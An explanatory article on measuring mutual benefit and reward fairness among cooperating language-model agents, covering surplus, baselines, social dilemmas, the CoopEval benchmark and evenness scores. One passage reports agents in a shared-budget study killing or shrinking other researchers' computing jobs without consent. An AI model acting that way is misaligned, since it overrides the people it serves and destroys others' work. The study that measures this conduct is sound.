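# Mutual benefit and reward fairness among cooperating language-model agents

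## What it means for an agent to lose by cooperating

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses each action, such as sending a message, running code or placing an order, to pursue a goal that a person has set. Developers often run several agents together. The agents may work as a team on one task, or each may act for a different person while sharing a budget, calendar or market with the others. Cooperation can raise the group's total earnings and still leave one agent with less than it would have had alone.

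Suppose that agents A, B and C earn 6, 6 and 3 points when each works alone, which makes 15 in all, and that they earn 30 when they work together. Here are two ways to divide the 30:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| Division X | 16 | 12 | 2 | 30 |
| Change from working alone | +10 | +6 | −1 | +15 |
| Division Y | 18 | 8 | 4 | 30 |
| Change from working alone | +12 | +2 | +1 | +15 |

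Under X, agent C loses by cooperating, because it had 3 points on its own and now has 2. Under Y nobody loses, although B gets a third less than under X, and A, already the richest, gets richer. X and Y have the same total, 30 points, and the same Gini coefficient and Jain index, the two usual measures of evenness, so these numbers don't show that C loses under X.

An agent's *payoff* is the points, money or completed work that it, or the user it acts for, gets from an episode (one complete run of the task). Its *baseline* is the payoff it would have had without the cooperation being studied. Its *surplus* is its payoff minus its baseline, and an agent loses by cooperating when its surplus is negative. This definition implies nothing about whether a model minds losing.

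*Mutual benefit* holds when every agent's surplus is zero or more. Economists call this individual rationality, or the participation constraint, because an agent that pursues only its own payoff has no reason to join an arrangement that gives it a negative surplus. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) apply this definition to language-model agents that bargain, requiring that each agent value the outcome at least as much as no deal. They distinguish it from efficiency (the achieved total as a share of the best possible total) and from envy-freeness (no agent would prefer another's share to its own). For instance, if 30 is the most the group can earn in the running example, X is fully efficient but not individually rational. Y is individually rational but not envy-free, because B and C would both prefer A's 18 to their own shares.

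When points can move freely between agents, the sum of their surpluses determines whether mutual benefit is possible. This sum equals the group's earnings minus the sum of the baselines, here 30 − 15 = 15. If it is zero or more, the points can be divided so that no agent loses. In X, moving one point from A to C would be enough. If the three agents had earned 14 points together, at least one would lose under any division.

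### Fair divisions with losers, unfair ones without

*Reward fairness* is how evenly the agents share the payoffs, or how closely each agent's share matches its contribution (the Shapley value is one way to compute such shares). It compares agents with one another, whereas mutual benefit compares each agent with its own baseline.

In *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define fairness comparatively. Two agents that are alike except for one protected attribute should expect the same reward. In their example, cars with human drivers share a road network with cars driven by an AI, and a car should not expect a lower reward because a human drives it. The definition includes no baseline, so it would still be met if sharing the roads slowed both kinds of car by the same amount and left everyone worse off.

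Mutual benefit and equality can each occur without the other. Division Y gives A 60% of the total, yet it benefits all three agents. If the same agents interfere with one another, earn only 6 points together and split them equally, each gets 2, and the surpluses are −4, −4 and −1. In a milder case, the group earns 15, exactly what its members earn separately. An equal split then gives each agent 5, which leaves A and B one point worse off and C two points better off. When the gains are large enough, an equal split can also benefit everyone, as when the group earns 30 and each agent gets 10.

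Cooperation can leave every agent worse off in practice. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) measures this as the score the better of two agents gets alone with the whole problem, minus the score the pair gets when each agent holds part of it. Both agents receive the pair's score, so their results are equal by construction. A positive tax means that the pair does worse than its better member does alone. If the pair also scores below its weaker member's solo score, both agents do worse together than alone.

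*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) has pairs of identical language models play a board game in which crossing a square uses up a chip of that square's colour. On boards the paper calls asymmetric, one player, Red, can reach its goal with its own chips, but the other, Blue, cannot. The baseline is the best score each player can get without any interaction, which is 70 for Red and 0 for Blue. The best joint score is 140. A 70–70 finish is equal and reaches that maximum, but Red gains nothing over its baseline. A 65–65 finish would also be equal, but Red would have lost 5 points by helping Blue.

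In the version where players promise to pay for each other's moves, the model LLaMA Maverick averaged 97% of the best joint score across all boards, with very little inequality. Yet on the asymmetric boards it never brought both players above their baselines, and neither did any of the other five models. A player who only matches its baseline also fails this test, so these results do not prove that Red was losing. They do show that one side can get nothing for its help even when the group score is nearly perfect and the payoffs are nearly equal.

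### Losing once and losing regularly

A *chronic loser* is an agent, a role or a model whose average surplus stays negative over many episodes. A negative surplus in a single episode means little. Suppose the group sometimes ends in division X and otherwise in division Y, and C's surplus is −1 under X and +1 under Y. If X occurs in one episode out of ten, C averages +0.8 and benefits overall despite its occasional losses. If X occurs in six out of ten, C averages −0.2 and is a chronic loser, even though it gains in the other four.

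Economists have matching versions of the participation constraint. The strict version (ex post) requires that nobody regret taking part once the outcome is known. The weaker version (ex ante) requires only that taking part be worthwhile on average, judged beforehand. An agent that loses chronically fails even the weaker version, so chronic loss deserves more attention than a single bad result.

### Individual and shared rewards

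Payoffs are what agents or their users end up with. In machine learning, rewards are the numbers that a training procedure uses to adjust a model's behaviour, and they need not match the payoffs. With an *individual reward*, the procedure computes a separate number for each agent. Under division X, for example, C's number is 2. With a *shared reward*, every agent gets the same number, such as the total of 30. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) describes both forms, which differ only in that the shared form replaces each agent's own reward with the sum of all the agents' rewards.

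In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used shared reward to train a 120-billion-parameter model to run organisations of up to nine agents, with one chief executive and up to eight hired specialists. Their procedure adds up the rewards from every agent's actions and trains the whole organisation on the total, without estimating each agent's contribution. All the agents also run on the same weights, so no separate learner could end up worse off.

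The drawback of a shared reward is that it doesn't show how the total is divided. X and Y both come to 30. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) makes the same point about learners in general, noting that who receives the credit matters when each agent keeps its own reward, but that a learner given a single team reward cannot tell one allocation from another.

Training agents on a shared reward can hide how little one of them earns. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) tested small neural networks in a game where two agents score by picking apples, and apples grow only while someone cleans a river, which earns nothing. Agents trained on the average of both scores settled into one cleaner and one free rider in all ten trials, as did agents trained on their own scores. Compared with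 training on their own scores, the shared reward raised the collective score from 0.12 to 0.18 but lowered equality from 0.34 to 0.06, on a scale where 0 means that one agent takes everything. The cleaner received the same training reward as its partner even though it had almost no apples. Wei and colleagues measured no solo baseline, so the result shows severe inequality but not whether the cleaner would have done better alone.

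Shared reward also lets an agent do little and collect the full amount. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes such "lazy agents" as a persistent problem in training both older multi-agent systems and those built on language models.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the running example C loses because of how the group divides its earnings, even if A and B cooperate fully. An agent can also lose because its partner does not cooperate. The standard model of this is the prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950. Two players choose at the same moment, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual numbers, the payoffs (row player first) are:

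| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so two self-interested players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. A *social dilemma* is a situation like this, in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate.

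Take the 1 point that each player gets when nobody cooperates as the baseline. Mutual cooperation then gives both players a surplus of +2. A lone cooperator has a surplus of −1 while the defector has +4. The total in that lopsided case is 5, more than double the 2 points that mutual defection yields, so a group score would record exploitation as a big improvement on no cooperation. The numbers also separate bad luck from chronic loss. Two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points a round, so each loses in every second round and still gains 1.5 a round overall. (Steady cooperation, at 3, would suit them better.)

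How often a language model cooperates in this game can depend on how the prompt presents its persona. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, ran the game for ten rounds with these payoffs and varied only the presentation of the same strategic persona. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain presentation and 23.0% with a descriptive one. For a DeepSeek model, the largest difference between presentations was under 8 percentage points. A loss observed with one prompt may therefore not occur with another.

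### Who bears the loss, and why to look for it

If A, B and C all work for one person on one task, that person has 30 points however they are divided, and C's 2 points are an internal accounting entry. The loss becomes real when C acts for somebody else. Wyse and colleagues argue that an agent acting on someone's behalf must put that person's interests first and should cooperate only where both sides benefit. In their example, a person who shares banking credentials with an agent would not want it to accept a bad bargain just because the other party asked nicely. A loss also has consequences in the training signal of an agent that is still learning, since that signal shapes what the agent does next.

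The plainest reason to check each member's outcome is that a group's total score can hide individual losses. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), 4 to 16 researchers each had one agent and shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models often killed or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. The group usually scored higher in episodes where this happened than in episodes of the same scenario where it didn't. Cutting some of those jobs may have been justified, since the budget could not cover them all, but the group score doesn't show that any researcher lost work.

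The owner of an agent that loses by cooperating may also withdraw it. C's owner gets 3 points by leaving and 2 by staying. If C's departure ended the cooperation altogether, A would drop from 16 points to 6 because it had kept one point too many. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a version of the prisoner's dilemma with a third move, opting out, which is worth more than mutual defection and less than mutual cooperation. In that version, the best reply to a defector is to leave. But an owner has to notice the loss to act on it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market in which agents traded employees' belongings, people with the weaker model got worse prices and did not notice. Where that is typical, the loss may continue until someone measures it.

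Training can lead a learning agent to stop cooperating, even if no owner withdraws it. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* reports a test with two small learning agents acting as chefs. When intermediate credit went only to the chef who performed the action instead of to both, the return fell by more than 65 points to 0.4, presumably because the other chef had too little to learn from.

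Cooperation can break down even when it benefits everyone. Piche and colleagues trained several openly available language models on individual rewards in three social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with the name and labels removed. In all three games, the models drifted to the greedy strategy and earned low rewards, although mutual cooperation would have given both sides more. A surplus of zero or more therefore does not guarantee that a learning agent will keep cooperating, since defecting may earn it an even higher reward. Continuing to cooperate regardless is not safe either. GPT-OSS-120B, set to think only briefly, was so cooperative that the greedy agents could exploit it.

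## Choosing the payoff to count and the baseline to compare it with

Whether an agent loses by cooperating depends on which payoff the tester counts and which baseline the tester subtracts from it. Changing either can turn a measured loss into a gain, even when the agents behave the same way.

### Points, tasks, money and the user's own valuation

Game points are the simplest payoff to count, because the rules define them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instructed each language model to maximise its own total points, so points were those agents' only payoff. Outside a game, the tester has to decide what to count instead.

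A tester who counts completed tasks as the payoff must decide what a part-finished task is worth. Paliskara and colleagues, whose agents shared an overnight computing budget, used three schedules to value partial work and weighted each job by the priority that its user's message implied. Some jobs had 40 pieces worth 0.4 each. Some had two stages worth 12 each, and the second stage needed the first. The rest had ten pieces that fell in value from 2.6 to 0.15. If the budget ran out after 40% of the work, a job with equal pieces earned 40% of its value, a two-stage job earned nothing, and a job with falling values earned 73.5%. The agents saw only the deadlines and consequences in their users' messages, not these numbers, so a user could get a low payoff because the agent and the researchers read the same message differently.

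A task score can also merge several people's payoffs. In the same researchers' clinic test, agents fit urgent patients into a full calendar by moving routine appointments. Each urgent booking counts as a success only if the urgent patient gets a slot by the deadline and the displaced patient gets a new one. A failure could mean that either patient lost out.

Money is easy to add up, but the price alone doesn't show how much a user gained or lost. Paying $40 for something is a $10 gain for a user who values it at $50 and a $5 loss for one who values it at $35. The user's own valuation is closest to what matters, and Albayaydh and Zhao's definition of individual rationality relies on it. The tester has to collect this valuation before the episode, because people may adjust it afterwards to fit the result. In a group-booking test by Paliskara and colleagues, some users ask to pay more than an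 even share so that others pay less. A tester who counts only money will record these users as worse off when the agents do what they asked.

### Effort and token cost

Cooperation requires messages, and each message uses model calls. *DPBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents compete simultaneously for the same resources, recommends either an explicit rule for who takes what first or several rounds of negotiation. It reports that one gain in coordination required about 4–5 times more model calls per episode. By comparison, adding one paragraph to the prompt reduced deadlocks, in which the agents block one another and none can proceed, from 90% to 0%.

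Subtracting the resources an agent uses can turn a small surplus into a deficit. In the running example, suppose agent C uses calls worth 0.5 points when it works alone and 2 points when it cooperates. Under division Y, its net payoff is 4 − 2 = 2 and its net baseline is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so its surplus falls from +1 to −0.5.

Subtracting the cost makes sense when the person who receives the payoff also pays the bill, and when both amounts are in money or can be converted into it. The tester must then subtract the cost from the baseline too, because working alone also uses tokens. If there is no sensible conversion, it is better to report the number of calls next to the surplus. In the shared-budget test, tokens spent on users' jobs come from an allowance that is worthless by morning, so deducting them would penalise users for using tokens that would otherwise go to waste. The agents' own reasoning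 and messages, however, are a real expense. A single pass of teams of Claude Opus 5 agents through 74 scenarios processed about 3.4 billion tokens.

### Payoffs without a common unit

Even if a tester measures two agents' payoffs well, the payoffs may not be comparable. For example, adding a win to 12 points doesn't give a meaningful total. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) runs language models through 24 games and records different outcomes depending on the task, including payoffs, wins and losses, and whether an agent reached its goal.

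Nash (1950) faced this problem in *The Bargaining Problem*, which models bargaining between two people. He describes each person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person likes better. If *u* is such a function, then so is *au* + *b* for any positive *a*, so preferences don't determine the zero point or the size of the unit. Nash sets the zero at the outcome in which the two do not cooperate, but *a* can still be chosen separately for each person.

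Subtracting a baseline fixes the zero point, so the sign of a surplus shows whether an agent gained or lost, but it does not fix the unit. Under division X the surpluses are +10, +6 and −1, which add up to +15. If C's user counts in units a twentieth as large, C's −1 becomes −20 and the sum becomes −4. C loses in either unit, but the sum changes sign. Checking for mutual benefit therefore requires no common unit, but adding surpluses, ranking them or computing a Gini coefficient does require one.

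In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which are worth 8 to Bill, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife, which are worth 20 to him. Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him for goods worth 9. Bill gains 12 and Jack 5, but Nash describes the utility functions as arbitrary, so it doesn't follow that Bill did better. Tripling all of Jack's numbers would raise his gain to 15 without changing any of his preferences. Nash's solution maximises the product of the two gains, and tripling Jack's numbers triples every product, so the same swap still has the largest one.

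Money can serve as the common unit. When each bargainer values money roughly in proportion to the amount, Nash's solution gives both the same money profit. If Bill's and Jack's numbers were dollars, the best swap plus a cash payment would leave each of them $9 better off. The same sum can still matter more to one user than to another, for instance if one is much poorer.

Another remedy is to rescale every payoff so that each agent's worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, which philosophers call the zero-one rule. Daniel Hausman argues that this rule is the only way to compare different people's preferences and that it is unfair. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman has not shown it to be the only way. The rule also requires each agent's payoffs to have a maximum and a minimum. On an unbounded scale, the distances above and below any option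 are infinite for everybody, as a forum post on Hausman's argument, *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, explains.

A test by Paliskara and colleagues illustrates the charge of unfairness. Four users each want a code change in a software release, but the checks need 130 minutes and the release closes after 105, so one change has to wait. One change closes a security hole that customers are already asking about, and another corrects examples that display wrongly in the documentation. On a zero-one scale, each is worth 1 if it gets in and 0 if it doesn't, so delaying the security fix counts as no worse than delaying the documentation fix.

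### Six baselines for the same result

We can show how much depends on the baseline by moving the running example to a shared workspace where B and C use a dataset that belongs to A's user. The group still earns 30 points and divides them as in X (16, 12, 2) or Y (18, 8, 4), so only the baseline changes.

| Baseline | A | B | C | Losers under X | Losers under Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo result | 6 | 6 | 3 | C | nobody |
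| No deal | 6 | 4 | 1 | nobody | nobody |
| One-shot equilibrium | 6 | 6 | 5 | C | C |
| Guaranteed amount | 4 | 3 | 0 | nobody | nobody |
| Equal share | 10 | 10 | 10 | C | B and C |
| Coordinator | 17 | 7 | 9 | A and C | C |

The solo result shows whether an agent would have done better working by itself. It is a suitable baseline when working alone is the agent's real alternative. The solo run should use the same model and prompt, and only the resources the agent would actually have. In one of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios, for example, four users have jobs that need 288 million tokens and a joint budget of 100 million. If each solo run could spend the whole budget, the baselines would almost certainly add up to more than any joint plan could deliver, so at least one user would fall short of their baseline however well the agents cooperated. A run labeled "solo" may also not provide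 a baseline for each user. In the software-release test, the solo agent handles all four users' changes, so its result is a standard only for the group. If an agent can't do the task alone at all, like Blue in Wyse and colleagues' board game, its solo baseline is 0 and even the smallest share counts as a benefit.

In a negotiation the natural baseline is the no-deal outcome, which economists call the *disagreement point* and Nash sets to zero. In the example, A's user withdraws the dataset if talks fail, which leaves B with 4 points and C with 1. C's 2 points under X now look like a gain, although C could earn 3 if it kept access to the data. The no-deal baseline therefore favours whoever can make failure worse for the others. Nash rules this out by assuming that neither person can affect the other without consent, but agents in a shared workspace can. The philosopher David Gauthier, who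 also reasons from bargaining, excludes gains and losses from coercion when he sets the bargainers' starting point. A more common mistake is to score no deal as 0 because the game's rules do, even though the user has another offer.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. The one-shot equilibrium is what self-interested agents would reach if they met once, with no agreement and no future dealings. It is a suitable baseline for social dilemmas, where the alternative to cooperation is that everyone uses the same resources selfishly. In the example, C can read the results that A and B leave in the workspace, so it earns 5 points without contributing anything. Y gives C only 4, so against this baseline, the division that benefited everyone before leaves C worse off. An equilibrium that nobody can calculate may still be measurable. *Competition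 and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) ran agents in isolated sessions and told them to maximise their utility in the current round and ignore later ones. In repeated play they converged on the Nash equilibrium, with small random deviations. One difficulty is that a game may have several equilibria, and an agent may do well in one and badly in another. For example, two agents that must choose the same file format have one equilibrium for each format.

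The guaranteed amount is the most an agent can secure whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, it is 1, because a player who defects never gets less. An agent whose average falls below this amount could have done better through its own choices alone, even against hostile partners. Falling below it is therefore a useful warning sign, but the standard is lenient. If A and B could delete C's files, C's guaranteed amount would be 0, and no division of the 30 points could leave C below it unless C had to contribute points of its own.

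If one agent gets more than an equal share of what the group earned, another must get less. Comparing payoffs with equal shares therefore measures reward fairness, which may be the right thing to measure if the agents have equal claims on the result. This baseline works poorly for tasks that are worth little until they are finished. Paliskara and colleagues gave some teams an extra agent to direct the others and told it not to aim for equal shares of the computing budget, because an even split might leave every task unfinished.

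The last baseline replaces the team with a *coordinator*, a single agent that serves all the users at once. In the table the coordinator earns 33 points, so no division of the team's 30 can match it for every user. A loses a point under X even though it has 10 more than it would have alone. A loss means that one shared agent would have served the user better, which an organisation needs to know when choosing between one agent and several. In the shared-budget test with Claude Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64% of the best achievable result and the team reached 30%. But the coordinator sees every request in one context, which users who want to keep information from each other may not accept. It may also sacrifice one user's request. The best plan in the software-release test leaves out the documentation change, so a coordinator that follows it gives that user a baseline of 0, and the comparison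 cannot show a loss for that user however badly a team performs.

The tester should choose the baseline before looking at the results, because the choice can change the conclusion. The baseline should reflect what would actually have happened without the cooperation.

### CoopEval's games and mechanisms

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested six models released in 2024 and 2025 on four social dilemmas. They ran every combination of models three times, including combinations with copies of the same model. The prompts left out the names of the games and gave the actions neutral labels.

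| Game | Everyone defects | Everyone cooperates | Cooperating when the others defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 2 players | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Traveler's dilemma, 2 players | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Public goods, 3 players | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Trust game, 2 players | 4 | 10 | 0 (investor) or 2 (partner) |

In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both get that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets that price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other. In the public goods game, each of three players keeps 1 point or puts it into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally among them. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides whether to share the returns. If the partner keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the partner gets 20.

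In all four games, each player's payoff when everyone defects is also its one-shot equilibrium payoff and the most it can guarantee itself. Three of the baselines are therefore equal, which makes a loss easier to interpret than in most real tasks.

The researchers played each game as it stands and then with four *mechanisms*, changes to the rules that make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player:

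- With repetition, the same players meet again with 80% probability after each round and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- With reputation, partners change every round and players see one another's records. A fuller version adds the records of past partners.
- With mediation, players may hand their move to a mediator whose plan is public, for example to cooperate if everyone delegates and otherwise to defect.
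- With contracts, players agree on payments attached to particular actions. These payments move points between players without creating any.

For mediation and contracts, the models themselves propose the designs and vote on them.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If some combination of actions gives every player strictly more than a Nash equilibrium of the game does, the players can obtain those higher payoffs in equilibrium with mediation or contracts. They can also do so with repetition or the fuller form of reputation, if another round is likely enough. The resulting equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that no player gains by changing strategy at any point, even after someone has deviated.

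The proof relies on a threat against players who deviate. With repetition, each player cooperates until somebody deviates, and plays the old equilibrium from then on. Let *p* be the probability of another round in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. A player who keeps cooperating expects 2/(1 − *p*) points in total. A player who defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good if *p* is 0.5 or more. At the 0.8 used in the experiment, cooperating yields an expected 10 points and defecting yields 7. With mediation, the mediator cooperates only if everyone delegates, so a player who refuses to delegate gets no more than the old equilibrium payoff. A contract can make the others pay each player who cooperates, and these payments cancel out when everybody cooperates.

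The theorem's baseline is the one-shot equilibrium, and every agent must gain over it. If the equilibrium payoffs in the running example were 6, 6 and 3, and the agents could reach both X and Y, the theorem would apply to Y but not to X, where C gets less than its equilibrium payoff. The theorem also proves only that cooperation is possible, and universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

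### Reading the scores

To combine the games, Tewolde and colleagues rescale each payoff:

score = (payoff − payoff if everyone defects) / (payoff if everyone cooperates − payoff if everyone defects)

A score of 0 is the baseline payoff, and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator scores −1 and the player who exploits it scores 2. The table gives each model's average over all games and partners.

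| | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Reputation, fuller | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.132 ± 0.065 | 0.496 ± 0.176 | 0.344 ± 0.156 | 0.259 ± 0.158 | 0.243 ± 0.063 | 0.450 ± 0.117 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.090 ± 0.036 | 0.535 ± 0.152 | 0.399 ± 0.117 | 0.315 ± 0.074 | 0.583 ± 0.127 | 0.778 ± 0.269 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.111 ± 0.056 | 0.624 ± 0.128 | 0.375 ± 0.164 | 0.273 ± 0.126 | 0.863 ± 0.086 | 0.557 ± 0.289 |
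| GPT-5.2 | 0.143 ± 0.022 | 0.588 ± 0.148 | 0.325 ± 0.141 | 0.281 ± 0.110 | 0.760 ± 0.112 | 0.831 ± 0.061 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.085 ± 0.037 | 0.627 ± 0.138 | 0.284 ± 0.147 | 0.146 ± 0.115 | 0.868 ± 0.071 | 1.055 ± 0.061 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.133 ± 0.038 | 0.650 ± 0.119 | 0.200 ± 0.158 | 0.089 ± 0.061 | 0.853 ± 0.075 | 1.138 ± 0.059 |
| All six | 0.072 ± 0.015 | 0.587 ± 0.141 | 0.321 ± 0.138 | 0.227 ± 0.097 | 0.695 ± 0.082 | 0.801 ± 0.037 |

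Without a mechanism, GPT-4o is the only model below the baseline. It cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in public goods, while the other models almost always defected. It sometimes worked out that one action was better whatever the others did, then randomised anyway to stay unpredictable. Each mechanism lifts its average above 0, but it still has the lowest score of the six models under repetition, mediation and contracts.

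Recalculating the error bars from the separate game results shows that they are standard errors across the four games. They mainly reflect how much a model's score differs from game to game, rather than how much it would change if the researchers repeated the same games. For GPT-4o without a mechanism, a 95% interval based on four games runs from about −0.34 to +0.07, so the average alone doesn't establish a loss across social dilemmas in general. The public goods game gives firmer evidence of a loss, because GPT-4o averaged 0.931 ± 0.005 points, while defecting every time guarantees 1.

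Contracts produce two scores above 1. In each of these games, full cooperation yields the largest possible total (in the trust game, exploitation yields the same total), and contract payments don't change the total. Two players in the prisoner's dilemma can earn at most 4 points together, so if one has 2.5, the other has at most 1.5. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averages 1.138, so some of its partners must have received less than full cooperation yields. Those partners may still have gained by cooperating, since 1.5 is above the baseline of 1. With reasoning, the same model scored 1.055 ± 0.061, which is within one standard error of 1.

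The rules of the games set the 0 on this scale. A measured alternative is what the same model earned in the run without a mechanism, where nothing in the rules supported cooperation. Under the fuller form of reputation, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 0.089, which is above 0 but below the 0.133 it scored without a mechanism. The difference is small enough to be noise, but it shows that the choice of baseline can change the conclusion in real data as well as in a constructed example.

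### What the averages can hide

Every model's average across the games is positive under every mechanism, but some results in individual games fall below the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557 under contracts, yet in public goods it received 0.846 ± 0.624 points, less than the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself. With that margin, the shortfall may be chance. Two shortfalls under the fuller form of reputation are clearer. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning averaged 0.947 ± 0.010 in public goods, and GPT-4o averaged 1.522 ± 0.144 in the traveler's dilemma, where the baseline is 2. Gains in other games outweigh these losses in the overall averages, but a user whose agent faces only one kind of task would not benefit from those gains.

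Averaging over seats can hide a larger loss. Suppose a model plays the trust game against a copy of itself, always invests and never shares. The investor gets 0 and its partner gets 20. The model's average is 10 points, a score of 1, the same as if both copies had cooperated fully. If the seats belong to different users, the investor's user has lost the 4 points they would have got by refusing to invest.

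The averages also depend on the mix of partners, because they give all six models equal weight. Tewolde and colleagues therefore simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common over 1,000 steps, and scored each model against the final mix. Under contracts, Claude's score rose from 0.557 to 0.798 as the models that sometimes defected became rarer. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning fell from 1.138 to 0.999, so its score above the level of full cooperation had depended on partners that died out in the simulation. GPT-4o fell from 0.450 to 0.372 under contracts and from −0.132 to −0.335 in the plain games.

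## Scoring mutual benefit and fairness

A tester can compute scores for mutual benefit and for fairness from the payoffs and baselines, though most of the fairness formulas don't use a baseline.

The table applies both kinds to the running example, with the solo results (6, 6 and 3) as baselines. Here *x* is an agent's payoff, *s* is its surplus and *n* is the number of agents. Division X gives the agents payoffs of 16, 12 and 2, and division Y gives them 18, 8 and 4.

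| Score | Formula | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual benefit | every *s* ≥ 0 | no | yes |
| Share of agents at or above baseline | agents with *s* ≥ 0 ÷ *n* | 0.67 | 1 |
| Smallest surplus | min *s* | −1 | +1 |
| Summed shortfall | Σ max(0, −*s*) | 1 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | sum of the gaps between all pairs ÷ (*n* Σ*x*) | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Jain index | (Σ*x*)² ÷ (*n* Σ*x*²) | 0.743 | 0.743 |
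| Lowest to highest payoff | min *x* ÷ max *x* | 0.125 | 0.222 |
| Nash welfare | product of all *s* | −60 | 24 |
| Alpha-fair score, α = 1 | Σ ln *x* | 5.95 | 6.36 |
| Alpha-fair score, α = 2 | −Σ 1/*x* | −0.65 | −0.43 |

### Scores for mutual benefit

The first row applies the definition of mutual benefit as a yes-or-no test. Like the stricter test that Wyse and colleagues use, it treats a loss of 1 point the same as a loss of 100.

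The share of agents at or above baseline has the same weakness, and it is also less sensitive to a single loser in larger groups. With one agent below baseline, the share is 0.67 in a group of three and 0.99 in a group of a hundred. The smallest surplus isn't diluted by group size, and it identifies the agent that did worst relative to its baseline. The summed shortfall is the number of points needed to bring every loser back to its baseline. The smallest surplus and the summed shortfall both require payoffs in a common unit.

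To find an agent that loses consistently over many episodes, the tester should average each agent's surplus first and then take the minimum. Taking the minimum first can suggest a consistent loser where there is none. When two players in the prisoner's dilemma take turns exploiting each other, the exploited player has a surplus of −1 in each round, so the smallest surplus averages −1, even though each player's own surplus averages 1.5 points a round.

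### Why X and Y tie on evenness

The Gini coefficient adds up the payoff gaps between all pairs of agents and divides the sum by *n* times the total payoff. Under X the gaps are 4, 14 and 10, which sum to 28, and 28 ÷ (3 × 30) = 0.311. Under Y they are 10, 14 and 4, which give the same result. With three agents, the formula simplifies to twice the gap between richest and poorest, divided by three times the total. The middle agent's payoff has no effect, so any division of 30 points among three agents has a Gini of 0.311 if the richest and poorest are 14 points apart.

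*A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation in Shared Computer Systems* (Jain, Chiu and Hawe, 1984) proposed a score now called the Jain index. It was designed to work for any number of users, ignore the unit, stay between 0 and 1 and respond to every change in the allocation. The ratio of lowest to highest payoff fails the last requirement, since payoffs of 1, 3 and 5 give the same ratio as 1, 4 and 5. The Jain index is also easy to interpret. If $20 is split equally among 10 people out of 100, the index is 0.10, the fraction of people who got something.

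The Jain index does depend on the middle agent's payoff, so X and Y tie on it for a different reason. Going from X to Y, B loses 4 points, 2 to C and 2 to A. The transfer to C makes the division more even and the transfer to A makes it less even. These effects cancel, and the squared payoffs sum to 404 in both cases.

Both ties are exact because of the numbers in the example, but the problem is general. If B and C swap payoffs in division Y, the agents get 18, 4 and 8, and B gets 2 points less than it would earn alone. Any score that depends only on the list of payoffs, and not on who gets which, stays the same. A better evenness formula can't fix this, because it would still leave out the baseline, which is what each agent would earn alone.

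The ties also occur outside constructed examples. The board game of Wyse and colleagues has a version in which players swap chips directly instead of promising to pay for each other's moves. With direct swaps, LLaMA Maverick's average total fell from 97% to 91% of the maximum, and its Gini rose from 0.05 to 0.10. Yet on the asymmetric boards, both players beat their baselines in 42% of games (±16 points) with direct swaps and in none with promises. The totals and Ginis cover all board types, not just the asymmetric ones. Still, anyone choosing between the two versions by total and evenness would have picked promises, under which mutual gains never occurred on the asymmetric boards.

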